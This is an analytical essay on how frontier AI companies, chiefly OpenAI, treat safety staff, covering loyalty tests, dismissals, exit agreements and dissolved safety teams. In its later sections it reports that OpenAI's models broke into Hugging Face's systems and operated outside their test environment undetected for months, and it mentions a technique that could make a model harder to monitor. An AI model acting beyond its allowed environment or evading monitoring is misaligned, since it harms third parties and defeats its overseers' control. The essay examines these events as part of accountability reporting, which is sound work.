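The case against relying on influence is that earning it may change the person. One engineer interviewed by Widder and colleagues suggested rising into leadership and changing things from there, but thought this would require holding on to your ideals while being willing to "compromise your ideals quite heavily". Career advisers who recommend some safety jobs at frontier companies also warn that a newcomer's colleagues can gradually talk her out of her worries, and that she may be swayed for social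 rather than intellectual reasons. High pay, often tied to staying several years, makes it harder to leave. Her colleagues might also change her mind with good arguments, and it can be hard for her to tell the difference.

In the survey by Widder and colleagues, some respondents said that trust, respect and easy access to executives made it easier to raise concerns, while others said that a friendly boss or the owners' attempts at bonding made it harder. One man found it easier to object when working remotely because he cared less about his manager's opinion. A safety lead who is close to the executives could therefore have more influence but be less likely to use it.

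### The bargaining power of researchers

Rare skills can give employees influence without any show of loyalty. In *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 Brookings commentary, a venture capitalist argued that staff at AI companies may be the most powerful workforce in modern history. One expert had estimated that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, though the number had since grown. Standout researchers earned $5 million a year or more. Staff had opposed military contracts, asked regulators to investigate their own employer and forced executives to create new oversight bodies. According to the author, executives privately agreed with the argument.

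More recently, OpenAI staff who raised concerns about the company's political activities also obtained meaningful clarifications and commitments, according to *What should you do next?*, an appeal to OpenAI employees by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours. An employee the company can't do without has little need to prove her loyalty before she objects. Junior staff lack that protection, and several senior people told Rakova and colleagues that coworkers listened to their concerns because of their seniority.

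The more an employee's departure would hurt the company, the stronger their threat to leave. Losing the best person at training models may delay the next product, but losing an evaluator who wants a delay may bring the release forward. Safety staff who also do work the company badly needs have more leverage, which gives them a reason to be useful besides earning trust. The most dramatic success of employee power at OpenAI, Altman's return as chief executive in 2023, also strengthened his position.

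The Brookings commentary accepts that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, because leaders control the enormous budgets for training models. Companies often replace employees who resign. In the study by Widder and colleagues, one engineer who quit learned that the company had hired somebody else, while another heard that the client had canceled the project. Many engineers in the study felt unable to risk quitting, because they had families to support or a work visa that would force them to find another job quickly or leave the country.

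Acting together is safer and usually more effective than acting alone. But in 21 interviews, Widder and colleagues found only one person who had tried to organize a union, and he was doing it alone. The petition that OpenAI employees signed in 2026 suggests that frontier companies may be different. 80,000 Hours warned OpenAI staff that their influence might soon disappear, which seems plausible if AI takes over more of the research that few people can do now.

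### Who agreed to talk

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. The most frightened employees were probably the least likely to talk, but contented ones also had little reason to, so the direction of the sample's bias is hard to tell. Referrals add to the bias, because people tend to recommend colleagues who share their views. Widder and colleagues asked for people with ethical concerns and make no claim about how common such concerns are.

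Anonymity makes people more candid, but it prevents anyone from asking the manager in the story for his version. An interviewee may think executives ignored her because she seemed disloyal when they actually found her evidence weak. Interviewees can describe a warning they softened, as Kate did when she avoided the word "ethics", but they are much less likely to notice a selection effect. Rakova and colleagues reported that some of their interviewees had left their organizations within about a year, but could not compare them with colleagues in other jobs.

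The experiences of fairness staff may not carry over to people who work on catastrophic risk. A fairness team can often show that a current product treats some group worse, whereas a catastrophic-risk team is usually warning about something that has never happened, so it may have less evidence. But catastrophic-risk staff may have more formal authority, because the leaders of frontier companies discuss catastrophe openly and have published rules about it. Few of the ethics staff in these studies had similar support.

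The largest gap in these studies is the perspective of the executives who decide whom to trust. Siva, the director, is nearly the only participant in a similar position, and he had never dealt with the ethics team. Executives could explain whether they discount warnings from people who never help with launches, or whether they have ever delayed a product because a trusted colleague asked them to. Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about the products they chose not to launch, so outsiders may not have heard of some of the best examples of successful persuasion.

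## Loyalty tests and dismissals at AI companies

Executives seldom tell interviewers which safety staff they trust, but a company usually has to give a public reason when it dismisses a safety advocate. In several well-known cases, the employee has said they were punished for dissent, while the company has said the employee broke a rule.

### Google and Timnit Gebru

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, co-wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. A manager told her to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names. Gebru set conditions, including being told who had reviewed the paper, and said she would arrange a date to leave if Google refused them. She also emailed an internal mailing list to criticize how Google treated women and minority staff. Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately, because parts of that email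 did not meet its expectations of a manager. Gebru says that she had not resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, told staff that the paper was submitted only a day before its deadline and ignored work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, responded publicly that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review. If his experience was typical, Google held Gebru to a standard it didn't apply to others. Outsiders would need Google's review records to check whether it was typical.

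The dismissal didn't silence her colleagues right away. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a letter of protest.

### The letter demanding Altman's return

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023, for not being "consistently candid" with it. By Monday, employees had written to the board threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. About 500 people signed at first, and eventually about 738 of roughly 770 did. Altman returned within days.

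Signing carried fairly little risk, because Microsoft had promised a job to everyone who left. It also protected employees' money, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and the sale would probably have collapsed along with the company. Refusing was harder. One employee told Business Insider that longtime staff with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late on Sunday night to urge them to sign, and that many people felt pressured. This account comes from a single anonymous source and describes pressure from colleagues rather than orders from executives. But several executives were among the first to sign, and everyone could see the names on the letter.

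When nearly everyone signs a letter, an executive learns much more from a missing signature than from a signature. Suppose that 539 of the 770 employees, or 70%, were committed to Altman's leadership and that all of them signed. The other 199 signatures then came from people who weren't committed. Seeing a name on the letter should raise an executive's confidence in that person's commitment only from 70% to 73%. For the 32 people who didn't sign, his confidence should fall to zero. In practice he could be less sure about the non-signers, since some may have been traveling or may dislike petitions. Spence's education requirement likewise stopped being informative once everybody met it.

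Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed the letter even though he had voted as a director to dismiss Altman. He said he regretted his part in the dismissal. A safety researcher could also have signed out of concern for safety, because moving the whole staff to Microsoft would have taken their work away from a nonprofit board's oversight.

Resigning was a much clearer signal of loyalty. Victor and Efrati reported in *Three Senior OpenAI Researchers Resign as Crisis Deepens* that Aleksander Madry quit on the night of Altman's dismissal, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job. The head of the team that evaluated potential risks from OpenAI's models had thus shown strong loyalty to the chief executive. Madry may just have thought that the board had acted badly, and his resignation is no evidence that he judged risks more leniently.

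### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to promise never to criticize the company and to keep the agreement itself secret. Those who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Many companies offer departing staff extra money for a similar promise, but OpenAI was unusual in threatening to take back earned pay.

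Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI governance, left OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement. He expected to lose equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people could afford to give up that much, and it made his criticism more believable because he clearly wasn't speaking for money. He later told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence, and that the communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Kokotajlo had begun to worry about the culture before the board dismissed Altman, so he was not a neutral observer by the time he left.

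Altman responded to the Vox story by saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents with such terms and his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since chief executives sometimes sign long documents without reading every clause. Vox also reported that some departing employees had only seven days to sign their papers. Within a week of the first report, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

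Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many people stayed silent because of the agreements, or what they would have said. The threat could silence people even if OpenAI never intended to carry it out. Hirschman expected exit to alert leaders to a problem, but outsiders learn much less from a departure if the person leaving can't explain it. Once researchers had signed, outsiders couldn't tell those who left content from those who left alarmed. The agreements are good evidence that OpenAI restricted criticism by former employees, but weaker evidence about what safety staff told executives while they still worked there.

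### Leopold Aschenbrenner and the loyalty question

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people and which the company dissolved in May 2024. OpenAI fired him that spring. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* relays his account from a podcast interview:

1. He wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its most important research secrets. He showed it to colleagues and some leaders, who mostly called it helpful.
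2. A few weeks later OpenAI had a major security incident, and he sent the memo to a couple of board members.
3. The board pressed the company's leaders about security. They were unhappy with him, and the human resources department gave him a formal warning.
4. He later sent some outside researchers a document about preparedness, safety and security. He says that he had removed anything sensitive and that sharing such documents was normal at OpenAI at the time.
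5. OpenAI objected to a line in the document about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. He replied that OpenAI had already published a similar timeline.
6. Before firing him, a company lawyer asked about his views on AI progress, his activities during the board's attempt to remove Altman, and "whether I and the superalignment team were loyal to the company".

Aschenbrenner also says the company told him it would have given him only a warning over the document if he had not sent the memo to the board.

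OpenAI did not respond to Transformer. *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* had earlier given a different reason. A person with knowledge of the matter told Woo and Palazzolo that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Woo and Palazzolo could not establish what information the two were accused of leaking. Izmailov worked on reasoning, though he had spent time on the safety team.

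Aschenbrenner's account of the lawyer's question is the most direct report of a loyalty test at a frontier AI company, and it rests entirely on his memory. An investigator looking for a leaker might reasonably ask about loyalty, because resentment is a motive for leaking. Aschenbrenner's opinion on whether the government should be involved in advanced AI, another topic he listed, is less obviously relevant to a leak investigation.

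The two accounts of the firing could both be true. OpenAI may have sincerely believed that the document was sensitive, and may also have punished him more harshly because he had bypassed the executives and gone to the board. The managers Jackall studied would have expected the harsher punishment. It is also more worrying for oversight, since a board can hardly supervise executives if employees risk their jobs by telling it about problems.

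Aschenbrenner was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter supporting Altman. Transformer reported that many of the non-signers had since left, but people who doubted Altman had their own reasons to leave.

### The October 2026 dismissals

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization, examine its internal records of the incident. METR published a detailed report in late August. On September 1, The Information reported on a technique behind Astra that might make the model harder to monitor. A month later, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the breach.

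Korbak and colleagues published a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies on October 8, and each of them also posted an account on X.

Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI. In the letter, the three say that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its internal policies as it went along, and that Korbak made every effort to follow the policies in place at the time. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes his statement that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. He said the company gave no details of what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reports that Korbak wrote, "Talking to METR was my job," and described a meeting with the head of safety, after which a security guard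 took his badge and walked him out.

Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning open to monitoring, which required talking to people outside OpenAI. According to the letter, he discussed the work with directors and top executives, believed that senior people supported it, and kept his managers informed. He also removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. He said on X that in his exit call, OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it and calls the stated reasons a pretext.

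Wang's case was about access to an executive's email inbox, which she had received to help with recruiting. She says she asked IT to remove the access when she no longer needed it. IT did not do so, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes, and asked IT again to remove the access. Wang had also coined "pacing", the term that the employees' petition *Pacing the Frontier* adopted for slowing AI development so that safety work can catch up.

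The three deny that they were the source for The Information. They point out that the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits, which is a reasonable argument about motive. They had also heard a rumor that one of them had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that OpenAI had never raised the rumor with them, so they had no chance to answer it.

All three had been useful to the company. Korbak helped write its safety strategy, and Wang co-led the team that builds structured arguments for whether a system is safe enough. They also end their letter affectionately, recalling that OpenAI is "nothing without its people", the slogan staff posted in support of Altman in November 2023. Their case suggests that ordinary displays of devotion don't protect safety staff. But they had mostly shown commitment to safety and to the mission, so we can't tell whether a year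 of helping products ship would have saved them.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI first said on October 1 that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and broken the trust their work required. After the letter appeared, the company repeated that an investigation had found violations of clear policies. It added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

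OpenAI has given few details. It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations, and did not connect the firings with METR or the Hugging Face investigation. It told NPR that the employees had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that their work with the evaluator was at least part of the problem, which fits what Korbak says he heard. METR declined to comment to NPR about the firings.

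OpenAI also gave NPR a memo that an unnamed research leader had sent to staff. The leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that OpenAI does not fire people for raising concerns. Hornsey's experiments suggest that critics who obviously care about the group will get this kind of friendly reception. Agreeing was also easy for the company, because it did not have to give anything up that day.

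Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between policies and norms. OpenAI says the policies were clear, and the three say they followed the working norms of the time. If OpenAI's safety staff routinely talked to outside researchers more freely than the written policy allowed, both statements could be true. The important question would then be why the company started enforcing the policy, and why against these three people.

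### The Signal chats and what happened next

More details emerged later in October. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, writes that OpenAI reportedly fired the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood, on the encrypted messaging app Signal.

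Using disappearing messages is real but weak evidence of leaking. An investigator might start out 10% confident that someone has leaked secrets. If 90% of leakers use disappearing messages, but so do 60% of innocent people in the same field because many care a lot about privacy, finding the setting turned on should raise the investigator's confidence only to about 14%. If just 10% of innocent people used it, the figure would be 50%. The right figure depends on how commonly AI safety researchers use disappearing messages on Signal, which OpenAI could have estimated by asking other staff.

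The setting also destroys messages that could have cleared the researchers. A company investigating a leak can legitimately object if employees discussed its work in messages that nobody can now read, whatever they contained. If OpenAI had a clear rule against using such messages for work, breaking it could itself be grounds for dismissal. But that would be a different charge from sharing secrets, and OpenAI has not publicly said which charge it means.

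On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Altman to ask what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies, and they asked him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of November 13.

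The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast to ship the models on time. The breach suggests that the warning was sound. If the account is accurate, it is good evidence that commercial deadlines overrode the warning, though not that OpenAI punished the employees for giving it.

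The three had worried that OpenAI would use their firing as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI included METR among the outside assessors it announced on November 16. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports safety researchers' complaints that the program fell far short of what Altman had promised.

### Punishment or enforcement

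Comparing the three with less worried colleagues who broke the same rules could reveal bias, but the comparison has to use dismissals per breach, not per employee. For example, a company might have 100 safety staff and 1,900 other employees. Safety staff have far more reason to talk to outside evaluators, so 40 people in each group might share something they shouldn't. If the company caught and fired one in ten of these people regardless of their views, it would fire four from each group. Safety staff would then make up 5% of the workforce and half of the dismissals, without any bias against them.

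If the company instead fired four of the 40 safety staff and only one of the 40 others, bias would look more likely, but with such small numbers the difference could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's three dismissals are an even smaller sample. A pattern over many years would be more convincing, but only the company has the records needed to show one.

Companies may also punish people unequally for reasons other than hostility to safety. A company might forgive a star engineer with plenty of idiosyncrasy credit for talking to a journalist and fire a less trusted colleague for the same thing, regardless of either person's views on risk. The effect on a safety advocate is much the same. She has to keep the executives' trust or follow every rule perfectly, and following every rule is difficult when her job involves talking to outsiders.

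Knowing what prompted the investigation would help explain the firings. If OpenAI was looking for the source of The Information's article, it might have searched the messages of everyone who worked on monitoring and found unrelated breaches. That would explain why it fired three people at once for such different conduct. If the search began after the three had annoyed executives by pressing for limits on development, punishment would be the better explanation. The timing fits both explanations, because the article and the debate over pacing came within weeks of each other.

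Some of the facts should be easy to check. Wang's requests to IT and her message to the executive would be timestamped. If the records match her account, the email is a poor reason to fire her, and OpenAI's case would depend on the other violations it alleges. Balesni's messages to his managers would show what they knew and approved. If a manager approved his outside contacts and kept their own job, OpenAI would have to explain why only Balesni lost his job.

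American employers can usually dismiss someone without giving a reason, and lawyers often advise them to say as little as possible, so even a company with a strong case might not give written reasons. OpenAI may also be unable to describe a leaked secret without revealing it again. It could still show the evidence to the board's Safety and Security Committee and let the committee publish a conclusion.

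### Why unclear rules keep people quiet

Wang wrote that colleagues who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". The three had been gone for about a week when they said that fear was spreading among the staff, and they had an obvious interest in saying so. But they had worked closely with those colleagues and had presumably heard from some of them. A count of how often safety staff contacted METR or wrote to the Safety Advisory Group before and after October 1 would be much better evidence. A drop in contact with METR alone could just mean that people had started to follow the policy, but fewer internal warnings would be more alarming because no confidentiality rule forbids them.

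OpenAI could cause a chilling effect without having done anything wrong. For example, company policy might forbid one of ten useful conversations that an evaluator could have with an outside safety group. If she knows which one, she can have the other nine. If she doesn't know, and expects the company to find out and fire her for the forbidden one, each conversation adds a 10% chance of losing her job. If she will accept only a 10% risk, she will have one conversation and skip at least eight others that the company had no objection to.

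Colleagues of the three people OpenAI fired will learn to be more guarded, whether the cause was the three's views or real breaches. If there were real breaches, OpenAI won't describe them, so colleagues have to guess what they were. According to the people who were fired, who have given the most detailed account, Korbak's offense was talking to METR. A company with good grounds for a dismissal therefore has more to gain from explaining them, at least to its own staff, than its lawyers may realize.

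Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations. Clear rules would help, but they could also forbid nearly all contact, which would stop the evaluator in the example from having any conversations with them. No one could have written detailed rules in advance for an incident as unusual as the Hugging Face breach. For such cases, OpenAI could name someone who must answer requests in writing within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who acts on the answer. This would protect someone in Korbak's position fairly well, but it would do little for an employee whose concern is about the person giving the approvals, or about executives who don't want METR to hear the concern.

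## Reassigned safety leaders and dissolved safety teams

A company that wants less trouble from its safety staff rarely needs to fire anyone. It can give a team's leader another job or divide the team among other teams, without accusing anybody of anything. It may also do these things for good reasons that have little to do with safety. At OpenAI, seven such changes became public between May 2024 and August 2026:

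| Date | Change | Where the leader went | Who took over the staff and duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolved Superalignment | Ilya Sutskever founded his own company; Jan Leike joined Anthropic | The wider research organization |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Mądry lost the top job at Preparedness | Reasoning research at OpenAI | Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, with Tejal Patwardhan managing daily work |
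| October 2024 | OpenAI dissolved AGI Readiness | Miles Brundage left to do independent policy work | The chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, took the economists; other teams took the rest |
| Spring 2025 | Candela left the top job at Preparedness | Healthcare applications at OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group took the decisions; several teams shared the technical work |
| February 2026 | OpenAI dissolved Mission Alignment | Joshua Achiam became chief futurist, then resigned in July | Other teams took its seven employees |
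| July 2026 | OpenAI merged safety with research | Johannes Heidecke left | Mia Glaese, with Saachi Jain under her as head of safety systems |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI divided the Preparedness work | Dylan Scandinaro moved to work on self-improving AI | A separate leader for each type of risk, all reporting to Jain |

### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023 and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. The company dissolved the team ten months later, when both of the team's leaders resigned.

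In a public explanation of his resignation, quoted by BTW Media, Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about "core priorities for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. According to Palazzolo's *What Altman Will Do to Make OpenAI Live Up to Its Name*, he complained that they gave the team too few resources and too little say over the company's work. He also wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman thanked him and agreed that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI said it would spread the team's work across its research.

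*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said it never got the promised computing power. According to Quartz's summary of Kahn's reporting, leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. In 2026 the New Yorker put the team's actual share at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, Tech Brew reports.

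The promise was vague. Spread evenly over four years, 20% comes to 5% a year. The 1% to 2% reported by the New Yorker's sources is still below that, unless they measured it against a total that had since grown several times over. The repeated refusals are clearer evidence than any percentage that the team couldn't get what it asked for.

Leaders may have refused the team's requests for chips because of a shortage rather than distrust. Every AI company was short of chips in 2023, and teams with a product to launch could make a more urgent case. But Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman that November, and a company lawyer later asked Aschenbrenner whether the team was loyal. The dates of the refusals would help to distinguish the two explanations. If leaders approved most requests before November 2023 and refused most of them afterwards, distrust probably played a part. If they had refused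 requests from the start, the shortage is enough to explain the refusals.

### Three heads of Preparedness

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe. Mądry, who set up the team, resigned on the night the board dismissed Altman. He later returned, and eight months after the dismissal OpenAI moved him to reasoning research.

Leaders told staff that Mądry would have a "bigger role within the research organization", The Information reported, but someone who saw the announcement thought the new job looked much less prominent. A former senior employee told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all".

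If the former employee is right, Mądry was an executive's ally and had real influence as a safety leader, but was still moved out of the post. His case would then support half of the optimistic view of loyalty. OpenAI released its first reasoning model two months after the move, so executives may just have wanted a scientist they trusted on their most important research. Moving trusted people out of oversight roles can weaken oversight even if no one intends that. The same executives would presumably leave a safety leader they distrusted in place, or wait for him to resign.

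Candela's move looks voluntary. He announced on LinkedIn in April 2025 that he had become an "intern" on a healthcare team, after many years as a manager who had grown distant from technical work. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete that he had helped prepare the new Preparedness Framework and would probably stay involved in some way. The company had put all governance of these risks under the Safety Advisory Group, led by Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. It had not publicly announced Mądry's move or Candela's. A former employee complained that even insiders could not find out what OpenAI had promised on safety, or whether anyone was carrying it out.

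OpenAI later hired Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness, and he started in February 2026. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. A spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," pointing out that the leaders for each type of risk all report to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Both sides accept that senior staff in existing teams now handle the separate risks, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether staff who work in different teams but report to the same person still make up a Preparedness team.

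A model might fall just short of the Critical thresholds for both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each leader could correctly report that the model had not crossed the threshold, even though the two capabilities together might make it more dangerous than either report indicates. Under the arrangement OpenAI describes, Jain or the Safety Advisory Group would have to consider the two reports together.

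Each of the three heads held the post for less than ten months and stayed at the company afterwards. Leaders who expect to move within a year have little time to earn idiosyncrasy credit and even less to use it. Their next jobs also depend on the executives whose launches they are checking.

### Smaller jobs

Brundage left on friendly terms. He had worked at OpenAI for more than six years and most recently led AGI Readiness, which studied how the company and society should prepare for artificial general intelligence. *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* (Meyer, 2024) reports that he left partly because OpenAI had put growing limits on what he could publish and because people often dismiss industry warnings as hype. He had shown Altman a draft of his announcement, and he encouraged others to keep working at the company. OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and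 early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because doing so might compromise his independence or appear to.

He wrote that no frontier company was ready for artificial general intelligence and added that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial. They could agree because he was not asking them to delay a particular product.

Brundage's job had been shrinking for years. He once worked on safety testing methods and current governance questions, but by the end he dealt only with a possible future superhuman system. Meyer notes that early employees of fast-growing technology companies often lose parts of their jobs to senior newcomers, and OpenAI had hired several people with far more political experience. Even so, his case resembles a narrowed mandate, because he kept the questions furthest from the next launch. Whether oversight suffered depends on whether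 the newcomers kept asking the questions he had given up.

The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is weaker evidence of lost oversight. Altman created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, and it had seven employees when OpenAI dissolved it 16 months later. Its purpose differed from Superalignment's, although The Next Web calls it that team's successor. It could remind colleagues of the mission, but it had no known power over launches, so dissolving it removed no known formal check.

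Facebook's Responsible AI group, which Candela led, is a clearer possible case of a narrowed mandate. Karen Hao reported in MIT Technology Review in 2021 that the group worked mainly on bias, such as whether an algorithm treated groups of users equally. It did much less about misinformation and polarization, which were harder to reduce without also reducing the time people spent on Facebook. The company objected that other teams worked on misinformation. That division would be sensible if those teams could change how Facebook ranked posts, but Hao's sources described proposals that failed because they would have reduced engagement too much. In 2023 the company, by then called Meta, split up the group and moved most of its members to generative AI.

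Bias was a real problem and deserved a team. A narrowed mandate is hard to notice because the team still does useful work that its members can be proud of.

Scandinaro's new job is also narrower than his old one, but it doesn't fit this pattern. He now works on AI that improves itself, which is central to what frontier companies are trying to build. If he is free to conclude that OpenAI should slow that work down, his new job threatens the company's plans more than his old one did.

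### Safety inside the research organization

Heidecke joined OpenAI in 2021 as a safety analyst and ran safety systems for two years. The July 2026 merger put his teams under Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer. Chen told staff that faster model training and much shorter release cycles had made safety harder to coordinate than ever. Gizmodo's generous reading is that the industry is young and the places where safety work is needed keep changing. The less generous reading is that OpenAI was cutting back its safety procedures to ship faster, though Gizmodo acknowledges that no direct evidence supports this.

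The case for merging safety teams into other teams is reasonable. A central team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them, as The Next Web points out, and the people who write its assessments are not those who work most closely with the models. The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had far more success when they joined a project at the design stage.

The case against merging safety and research is that a merger can hide disagreements between them. If they report to different executives, neither executive can overrule the other, so a serious dispute tends to go up to the chief executive and leave a record. After a merger, one vice president can settle it. She may settle it well, but the Safety Advisory Group and the board may never hear about it. The commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety* argues that the reporting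 structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left.

Whether merging a safety team into a product team helps depends on how many problems the team hears about and how often it presses for a fix. Suppose ten serious problems arise in a year. A separate team hears about five and presses for a fix every time. A merged team hears about eight, because its members sit beside the people building the models. The merger helps if the merged team presses for fixes to more than five of the eight, and does harm if it presses for fewer. It also matters which problems the team lets go, because they would probably be the ones that would delay a launch longest, and those may be the most serious.

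Microsoft gave a similar reason for breaking up its Ethics and Society team, which helped designers apply the company's AI principles to products. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported in 2023 that the team had about 30 members at its peak and about seven after a reorganization in October 2022. An executive told the team that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly, and that the team's work would move closer to the product teams. Microsoft laid off the remaining members in March 2023. It kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules for AI, and said it had added people elsewhere to do such work.

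In Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, Newton later described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company hires idealistic people to build safeguards, then gradually loses interest and cuts their funding. When some of them speak out, it dissolves the team in a reorganization and announces that the work is now everyone's responsibility. This fits parts of OpenAI's record, but OpenAI has also kept rebuilding its safety teams, which suggests that it did not simply want to be rid of its safety staff. It created Mission Alignment four months after dissolving Superalignment, and hired a new head of Preparedness after spreading that work across several teams.

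### Why a list of exits proves little

Gizmodo compares leading safety at OpenAI to drumming for Spinal Tap, the fictional band whose drummers keep dying. Many people have left, but that shows little without knowing the ordinary rate of turnover.

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that about 30 people had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Whether chance could plausibly explain that loss depends on turnover in the rest of the company. If one in five employees elsewhere in the company had left over the same months, a group of 30 would lose six people on average, and would lose 14 or more by chance only about once in a thousand times. If two in five had left, the average loss would be 12, and a loss of 14 or more would happen more than a quarter of the time.

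Two in five would be a very high departure rate for a growing company, so safety researchers probably were leaving unusually fast in 2024. But the calculation assumes that people decide independently, and friends often follow each other out. It also doesn't explain why they left. Kokotajlo thought people were individually giving up, but said he could not speak for all of them. Some went to Anthropic, which was eager to hire them.

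The departures of 2026 are harder to interpret because commercial leaders were leaving too. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer, Altman's deputy and the heads of safety and ethics all left within about a month. One source described the departures as an overdue clearing of underperforming leaders. The chief revenue officer had held the job for eight months, about as long as a typical head of Preparedness.

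Lists of exits also omit people who change jobs inside the company, as all three heads of Preparedness did, and people who join it. Both groups matter when judging whether there is a selection effect. A team that loses a worried leader and hires an equally worried one from Anthropic has lost experience and relationships, but its judgment may be no less cautious than before.

### What oversight produced

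A better test is whether internal risk work got worse after the changes, though some of the worst signs came before them. OpenAI staff had just nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch in May 2024, according to sources Meyer cites. Mądry still ran Preparedness then, and his standing with Altman evidently did not get the testers more time.

OpenAI's safety record in 2025 was mixed. In April, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model was not a frontier model. It had earlier released a research tool weeks before publishing the tool's safety report, which classed the tool as a frontier model. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, was broadly happy with the new Preparedness Framework but noticed that the company had dropped a promise to test versions of its models given extra training in risky fields such as bioengineering. Obsolete, which reported all this, added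 that Google had also released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. Competition may therefore explain the missing reports better than OpenAI's internal organization does. Samaa TV reported that Altman postponed a publicly downloadable model that summer because OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and could not withdraw the model after release.

The most serious failure was the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had been acting outside their test environment for months before anyone caught them, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledged that the company's monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. This is consistent with the warning that two employees had reportedly given executives months earlier. But the problem was missed under the old structure, since Preparedness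 still had its own head during those months and the merger with research came only at the end.

Some critics thought OpenAI was also slow to admit how dangerous its models had become. OpenAI rated the model High rather than Critical. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) in July that if the breach did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Under OpenAI's definition, a Critical model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. One successful break-in does not clearly meet the first criterion, but it comes close to meeting the second.

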